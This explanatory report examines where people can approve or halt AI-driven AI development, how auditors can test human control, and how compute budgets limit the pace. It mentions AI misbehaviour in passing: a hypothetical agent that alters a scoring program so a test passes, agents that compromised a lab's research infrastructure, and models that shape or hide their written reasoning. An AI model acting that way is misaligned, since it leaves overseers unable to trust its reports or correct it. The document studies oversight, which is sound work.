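# Human decision points in AI-driven AI improvement: compute, training runs, internal use and release

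## How AI improves AI, and where people can step in

An improvement loop is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce the next ones. AI developers have run mild versions of it for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The models now do a larger share of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase in May 2026.

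The idea of machines improving machines goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design an even better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's argument to the modern term recursive self-improvement, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised. The term means a loop in which each generation builds a better one, and the loop is "full" when no human takes part.

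Some companies apply the term to any help that AI gives in improving a model, and others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone, so two firms can make opposite claims about the same practice. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In its example of weak recursion, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its own successor, and the author knows of no historical case of this.

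People can still intervene when AI-driven improvement falls short of full recursive self-improvement. A decision point is a step where a named person or body can approve, refuse, halt or redirect the work. Where decision points can go depends on the kind of improvement loop.

### Three kinds of loop

In successor training, AI systems help build and train a new, separate model. Suppose a developer assigns fifty agents to its next model. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as writing code and starting experiments. Some of the fifty clean the training data, some write the training program, and some test the result. When they finish, the company has both the old model and the new one, so someone can compare them before anyone uses the new one.

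Anthropic runs a small-scale test of this. It gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the model does the rest of the work. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures don't show how much faster real training would be.

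In self-modification, a running system changes its own code, memory, tools or weights (the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds), and no separate new model appears. For example, an agent that repairs software for a bank might keep failing to find things in very large files, then rewrite its own search tool overnight and save a note about when to use it. It would be better at its job the next morning, without a training run or a finished product that anyone could inspect before the change took effect. An approver has to look for the moment of the edit, which may last a second.

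Field-wide improvement happens when many developers and researchers find gains that spread and add up, without anyone in charge. Suppose a university group publishes a method for training an equally capable model with a fifth less computing. Ten companies adopt it within months, and one of them publishes a refinement. Each company can decide only whether to use the method itself, not whether the rest of the field does. The Transformer, the network design that Anthropic says all current frontier models use, spread through publication in a similar way.

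Gains also spread without publication. In distillation, one model learns from another's output, such as its answers or reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that unauthorized distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. The original developer's decisions about what its model should refuse to do then don't carry over to the copy.

All of this can happen at once in one company. For example, an agent that has rewritten its own tools may use them to add a published method to the next model's training code. Requiring approval for that model's training would cover only part of the improvement.

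### From idea to release

Successor training has the clearest sequence of steps, so decision points are easiest to mark there. For example, a hypothetical developer might already use model A and want to build model B.

Work starts with research ideas, such as a new mixture of data, a change to the network, or a better way to score answers. Researchers, and agents running on model A, test these ideas in short training runs on small models. Most ideas fail at this point. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the stages an idea must pass through to matter. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any stage can delay the whole loop.

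The first large run is pretraining, in which model B learns from a very broad body of data. It can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication. Lawmakers use the same measure to set compute thresholds, above which legal duties apply. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Staff can use a checkpoint to test the unfinished model or to return to an earlier state if something goes wrong.

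The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which Model B attempts tasks, a scoring program or another judge marks the results, and the training process rewards whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill as an agent comes from this stage, but so do some bad habits, because a model can score well through tricks the task's designer never meant to allow.

Then staff test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, has chapters on how well the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research carried out outside evaluations.

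The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Model B replaces model A in the company's agents, which then start work on model C. The loop can therefore close before any customer has seen model B, which makes this step easy for outsiders to overlook. This already happens. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased internal models are behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to build its successor, would apply at this step.

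Release, if it happens, is the last stage. The stages overlap because staff test checkpoints while training continues, and internal use may begin with an early checkpoint. The table shows the usual division of authority at a large developer, though titles and exact powers differ.

| Step | What someone can decide | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | How much computing to buy or rent, and which projects get it | Executives, with the board for the largest commitments |
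| Research ideas | Which directions to pursue or drop | Research leads |
| Small experiments | Whether to start, extend or stop each one | Individual researchers, within limits that research leads set |
| Pretraining | Whether to start, halt or return to a checkpoint | Executives for the start, research leads during the run |
| Reinforcement learning | Which tasks and rewards to use, and when to pause | Research leads, with safety staff able to object |
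| Testing | Whether the evidence is good enough to go on | Safety staff, with advice from outside evaluators |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and agents may use the model, and for what | Research leads, together with safety and security staff |
| Release | Whether to release, restrict or withhold the model | Executives, on the advice of safety staff |

Company boards, cloud providers and regulators can also step in, but they are further from the daily work. A board can refuse a large investment or replace the chief executive, but it meets too rarely to decide on individual experiments. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out data centres, can refuse to supply computing or cut off a customer, but they generally know little about what a particular job is for. Regulators' powers depend on the law, which is still changing. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026),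 California proposed a shutdown power in November 2026.

Developers now treat internal use as a separate stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research (keeping models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments), internal deployment (testing and close monitoring) and external deployment. People have used some of these decision points. Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed after cutting off their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

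### What makes a decision point real

A process can have a named approver at every step and still run exactly as it would without them. Approval is a real decision point when the approver has the necessary information, has enough time, can enforce the decision, and does not rely only on the judgement of the system being judged. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) come close to the first three conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on failures of control, when they ask whether people can assess AI systems, recognise danger and act while intervention can still work.

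People need accurate information to make these decisions well. A research lead deciding whether to continue a training run might see a chart of steadily rising test scores without knowing that an agent changed the scoring program last week and made the test easier. She has full authority over the run but is relying on misleading information. Developers have caught problems like this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out as it works, but this method is becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Some models can now influence what their written reasoning shows, or complete complex tasks without writing any.

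Engineers may also have too little time to review changes properly. If agents propose 400 changes to the training code overnight and one engineer has four hours to approve them before the next run, each change gets 36 seconds. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check the agents' work in time. He would measure oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and grasp how serious it is. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. This suggests that people there still review the code, but the delay gives everyone waiting a reason to want faster reviews.

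Halting a training run has little effect if the team restarts it under another name with the same data and method. Even when a team complies with a restriction, computing can move to other models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. This did not evade the restriction, which covered only Astra, and a safety team may want researchers to move to less dangerous models. But the restriction did little to slow research in general. An earlier step had a broader effect because it stopped a service that many projects shared. On July 20, after agents had compromised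 its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training used, and reinforcement learning computing dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

The last condition, independence, is the most specific to AI. Suppose a committee of five must approve model B for internal use, and reads only a two-page summary that model B wrote of safety tests it ran on itself. All five members sign, but their approval depends entirely on the model's assessment of itself.

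People can hardly review the volume of work AI produces without AI help. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes, most of which Claude wrote. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is useful, but other checks would have had to catch the remaining two-thirds. Models from one developer may also share blind spots, so a second Claude may be a weaker check than an independent reviewer.

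Outside review can help, but it has limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in remarks reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details could give competitors a roadmap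 for going faster.

### How things stand in late 2026

The leading developers say that people still make the main decisions. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that people choose its research goals and which findings deserve more work, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". As partial support, it sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This measure is rough because it counts text, and one page of planning can direct a month of coding. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, and that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals.

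METR's outside study of Anthropic points the same way. According to The Indian Express, human researchers remain in control, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The Hyperdimensional essay notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and suggests that human researchers very often do the specifying. This is a guess by an employee of a competing developer that has its own interest in the answer.

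None of these companies promises that the arrangement will last. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the model's safety document, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In its September statement, OpenAI did not name any office or committee that decides whether to scale, pause or deploy, or describe what the decision-makers see before they choose.

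## Finding out who decides today

To check a laboratory's claim that people still decide, an auditor needs a list of the decisions, a record of who made each one, and some way to tell whether the person who signed understood what they were signing. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

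### A list of the work

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. For the American economy they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to help here. The first task listed, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

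Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a more detailed list for frontier AI companies in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. The table shows each phase with an example of a decision that an auditor might look for.

| Phase | Work it covers | A decision to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Which project loses its chips |
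| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | What result will count as success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Which data to leave out |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving the model to users | Whether an odd reading justifies stopping |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Which results to discard as faulty |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | What goes into the summary that executives read |

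The last column suggests that important choices occur well outside the "decide" phase. A company could have humans handle every item in that phase and still let agents choose which results its leaders see.

Epoch AI also rates each task for how much of it current AI does, on a scale that Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5:

- **AL0:** AI adds nothing.
- **AL1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for looking things up or polishing a write-up.
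- **AL2, "assists":** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person still makes the calls and joins the pieces together.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **AL5, "autonomous":** AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

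The step from AL3 to AL4 matters at least as much as the step to AL5 for deciding where to place human approval. Between AL3 and AL4, a person goes from making the choices along the way to mostly reacting to choices an agent has already made.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research. If so, a task list based on human work would miss the important part.

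### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents measurements of AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing. The first, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, puts Claude at the "leads" level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would require an AI system that finds a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without a person.

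IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack chat messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level.

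Claude therefore did much of the rating of its own contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The written records could also skew the result, whoever reads them. Agents leave long logs, but two researchers who drop a project over lunch may leave no record, so an index that relies on documents could miss some human decisions. Anthropic could test this by asking staff to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

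The rise since February is harder to attribute to a steady bias in the rater, because that would have affected both figures. But the rise may look more sudden than the underlying change. If most tasks were already near the top of the "collaborates" category, a modest improvement in the models could have moved many of them into the next category at about the same time.

The 26% is also a share of work, and decisions are not spread evenly across work. Dropping a research direction might take one person an hour and redirect thousands of hours of agent time. The definition of "leads" includes human approval, but an auditor can learn little from that, because a task could get the same rating whether the supervisor read every line or just clicked "accept".

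### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its staff's use of agents and found that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

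At that ratio, a person who works eight hours is responsible for about 25 hours of agent work. If each of those hours took ten minutes to check, checking would take about half the workday. OpenAI didn't report how much time its staff spend checking agent work.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found little high-level planning. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs. The growth in monitoring matters because an agent that watches a run also chooses which oddities to report. The research lead can still stop the run, but she increasingly depends on an agent to tell her when there might be a reason to.

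OpenAI's best evidence of continuing human control is its count of interventions. In the six months it examined, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This suggests that people were paying some attention and that the agents still needed them. But the count covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call the intervention rate the closest thing to a measure of staff understanding that either company publishes. They add that it cannot distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who saw a failure and asked for another attempt.

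A falling intervention rate would be just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude has very likely improved a lot, but the rate could also rise because users check its work less. The AI judge counts a session as successful when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, and users who stop checking also stop correcting.

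### Who picks the next step

Anthropic also tested whether its models could make some of the decisions that researchers still make. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

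There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

Anthropic picked moments where it already knew that the human choice had room for improvement, so those figures don't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. Similarly, a weaker chess player would look strong if asked only to replace a stronger rival's worst moves.

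A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose that researchers choose well nine times in ten, and that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time after a poor human choice and 30% after a good one. The 64% is Anthropic's result, and the other two numbers are only assumptions. The model would then have the better idea at about 33% of all moments:

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.4%

The model would win more than half the time overall only if researchers chose badly at about three-fifths of all moments. This is only an illustration, because the real sessions surely contain many moments that are neither good nor bad. The test is more useful for comparing models. On the same 129 moments, the newer model did clearly better than the older one, and Anthropic treats this as an early signal that the models' research judgement is improving.

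The test also covers only decisions made after somebody had chosen to start an investigation. In another Anthropic experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents tried to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the rubric had rewarded something narrower than Anthropic might have hoped. An auditor should therefore count the choice of rubric among the decisions.

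### When an agent writes the options

Records of who decided can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose agents come up with 40 ideas for the next training run, test them, and send a research lead the three most promising, each with an estimate of its cost. She chooses the second. The company would correctly record that a human made the decision, though agents had ruled out 37 of the options and written everything she knew about the other three.

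One development team has tried to record this difference. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model built for research and engineering, includes a study of how people and agents divided the work of building the model. The study covers 769 task records from 56 participants, along with agent logs. It separates who proposed a method from who selected it, and who diagnosed a problem from who carried out the fix. Agents often proposed methods and made revisions, while people made most of the final decisions and guided the work through feedback. The team studied only its own project, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but other laboratories could keep the same kind of record. The report also warns that agents may share blind spots, which is a reason to ask which options they left off a shortlist.

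Staff at the largest developers have described a similar dependence. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that his colleagues rely increasingly on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code any more. If that is common, the person approving a decision may be choosing among an agent's options based on an agent's account of the facts.

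### Review as the slow step

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines don't necessarily mean more value. The increase still matters for review, because if engineers spent the same time reading code as before, each line would get about an eighth of the attention.

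The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* links the resulting queue to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that does not get faster limits how fast the whole can go. For example, if writing code took 80% of a project's time and reviewing it took 20%, making the writing instant would speed up the project by at most five times. After that, only faster review would help. A company with this queue can hire more reviewers, let AI do more of the reviewing, or review less.

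Some evidence suggests that people are reviewing less. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code with fewer human review comments per line. The number of comments per line was far lower for code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say, and open-source projects may not resemble the inside of a laboratory. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described something similar at the company. He published a ladder of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third step, "pushing toward" the fourth. At the third step, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people manage only the exceptions, and at the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

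### Measuring decisions directly

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that come closer to the question of who decides. Several of the researchers work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They define a person's oversight of the research process as the extent to which the person understands it and exercises informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

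Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Agents produce more work to check and may make errors that are hard for people to spot, while researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot them. But agents also keep much fuller logs than people do, and staff could use the time they save to check the results. Which effect is larger has to be measured. The table shows the five metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend companies use to track oversight, and the effort they expect each to take.

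| Metric | What it could tell an auditor | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes the choices with the largest consequences | Lower |
| Researcher time allocation | Whether time saved on coding goes into checking | Lower |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without asking | Lower |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine the research process | Medium |
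| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Which defects got past review, and for how long | Highest |

AI use in high-stakes decisions is the metric most relevant to decision points, because it separates the few most important choices from routine work. An auditor could apply it by listing a laboratory's ten most consequential choices of the past quarter, such as the start of a pretraining run or the first internal use of a new model, and tracing AI's role in each. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report this metric to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that outside groups design surveys to measure it. They say it could raise significant concerns if AI use in these decisions rose at the same time as defects in AI-generated research.

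Surveys alone would be weak evidence of who decides. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff about AI's effect on their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. People may find it no easier to judge how much an AI system influenced a decision that felt like their own.

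Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics like these lag behind events and do not show when automation has gone too far. They note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a value of its published metrics that would trigger a limit.

### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues instead propose comprehension audits, which test the people rather than their output. An independent auditor picks a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to the training recipe. A contribution might involve hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

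The auditor studies the contribution and then calls in the people responsible for a meeting that resembles the oral defence of a thesis. They have to explain the work without AI help. One person need not know everything, but for each key aspect somebody in the group must have the answer. The required depth varies:

- **Deep understanding** of the architecture and design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it.
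- **Good familiarity** with the key findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internals and of the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can fully explain these yet.

The auditor grades the group. If the grade is too low, the team must pause development of that contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. The team can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to roll back releases already affected. The auditor checks only a sample, which keeps the cost modest, but any team could be audited. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to make people check their work more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them.

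They also anticipate the objection that staff will cram, learning the work the night before the meeting after approving it weeks earlier without understanding it. Cramming would still leave somebody who understands the work, which is better than nobody, but it would not make the earlier approval meaningful. An auditor could reduce the problem by giving little notice and asking why the team rejected particular alternatives at the time. Another objection is that people will answer with AI help, either during the meeting or by rehearsing an explanation that an AI system wrote for them. Supervision can deal with help during the meeting. Rehearsed explanations are harder to catch, though unexpected follow-up questions should expose someone who has only memorised the answers.

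A team can fully understand a dangerous change and still want to make it. Passing the audit would show that the people in charge knew what they were approving, but executives or regulators would still have to judge whether they should have approved it.

Access matters for any of these methods. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other auditors should ask for the same terms before they start.

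### Questions for an auditor

1. Which decisions last quarter committed the most computing or gave a new model the most access, and who signed each one?
2. Who or what drew up the options, and which options disappeared before the approver saw them?
3. What did the approver read, and did the system under review write any of it?
4. How long did the approver have, and when did they last refuse something or send it back?
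5. Can the approver, without AI help, explain what changed and what could go wrong?
6. If nobody had answered the request for approval, would the work have gone ahead?
7. If the company says that people "lead" or "supervise" the work, who assigned those labels, and has a person re-rated a sample?
8. What did the company withhold from the auditor, and which conclusions depend on it?

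## Setting the compute budget

The decisions that commit the most computing are usually made in the compute budget, where a company decides how many chips to pay for and who may use them. The budget is a convenient place for human approval because people can count chips and have time to think about a quarterly budget, whereas they can't closely read every change that thousands of agents propose. Whether the budget also controls the speed of AI-driven research depends on how much that research needs chips.

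### Why chips might set the pace

Suppose a team looking for a better training method replaces ten researchers with a thousand agents. By evening the agents have written test code for 500 ideas. To test each idea, the team has to train a small model with it, and its chips can run 20 such tests a day. The queue is now 25 days long, and more agents would only lengthen it. But if the agents could work out from theory, or from tiny runs, that 480 of the ideas were hopeless, the team could test the other 20 in a day.

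Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A common formula for research output is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour from people and agents. α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and economists call the inputs substitutes. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α).

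Suppose α = 0.5 and initially K = L = 1, so Y = 1. Labour then increases 100-fold while compute stays the same.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.

If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

With σ at 0.5, output could not exceed 2 even with unlimited labour. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone halves the compute for experiments after the agents arrive.

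| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output after halving experiment compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 29% |
| 2 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 5% |

So the same cut could halve the pace of research or barely change it. But this table covers only a cut to experiments. Agents also run on chips, so a cut to the whole compute budget would reduce their number too. In this formula, halving both inputs halves output whatever the value of σ, although human researchers, who don't run on chips, would soften the fall a little. A limit on total compute is therefore a more reliable control than a limit on experiments. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects available compute to set the pace almost entirely if AI ever takes over its own improvement completely.

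### Why the estimates of σ conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more the companies responded by buying extra compute per researcher, the easier it must be to substitute compute for labour, and the higher σ is. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

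Whitfill and Wu then made one change, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Their estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates cover the same companies and years but differ on whether useful experiments have to grow as models grow. The price of a single calculation fell sharply, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models became so much larger. Researchers who trust small tests will lean towards the first estimate, while those who have seen good ideas fail at full scale will lean towards the second.

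Neither estimate is solid. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Some of the gap may come from definitions. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it were constant, but one that changed over time could distort both, and Whitfill and Wu accept that their second estimate could then be "badly wrong".

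The first estimate is also sensitive to the compute price used. An alternative price lowers it from above 1 to 0.89, though the uncertainty range still includes 1. Using only the years from 2020 on gives an estimate of about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.67.

Other researchers have picked a value for σ instead of measuring it. *Efficiency vs Capability*, a 2026 model discussed below, assumes that research tasks are complements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses σ = 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in American data. With these values, 100 times the labour would produce about 25 times the output. But the 70% share is for research spending in general, and spending at an AI company may be very different.

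Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's evidence inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra chips and compare the results. This would be expensive, so a cheaper version would use AI labour instead of extra researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

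The formula suggests that σ would be hard to estimate from a survey of managers. Starting from equal inputs with α = 0.5, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ = 0.5 and by 46% if σ = 2, and few managers could tell those two apart from experience. The difference becomes obvious only after a very large increase in labour, which agents are now providing.

Some recent evidence suggests that chips are not a tight limit. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's outside study of Anthropic. METR estimates that the company has been improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would become a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. The doubling would be hard to explain if extra labour added nothing without extra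 experiments, unless compute for experiments also grew faster. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says it isn't confident in its conclusion about bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

### When a frozen budget would stop working

Cunningham and colleagues study the point at which AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as people or training chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a concern for whoever holds the compute budget because freezing the number of chips would no longer stop progress from accelerating.

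The loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and from those models back to better algorithms. To judge its strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

1. **The return to research**, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. They put it at about 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
2. **The research gain from a better model**, meaning how much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one.
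3. **The capability gain from better algorithms**, which they put at about 6.5. On this figure, doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index.

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, but below 1 the effect fades unless someone adds more people or chips. With the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second has to exceed about 0.15, meaning each index point would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

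Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the return per point so far. Claude gained about 16 points after February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, which comes to about 9% per point over those 16 points, below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, though the researchers expect the return per point to be rising.

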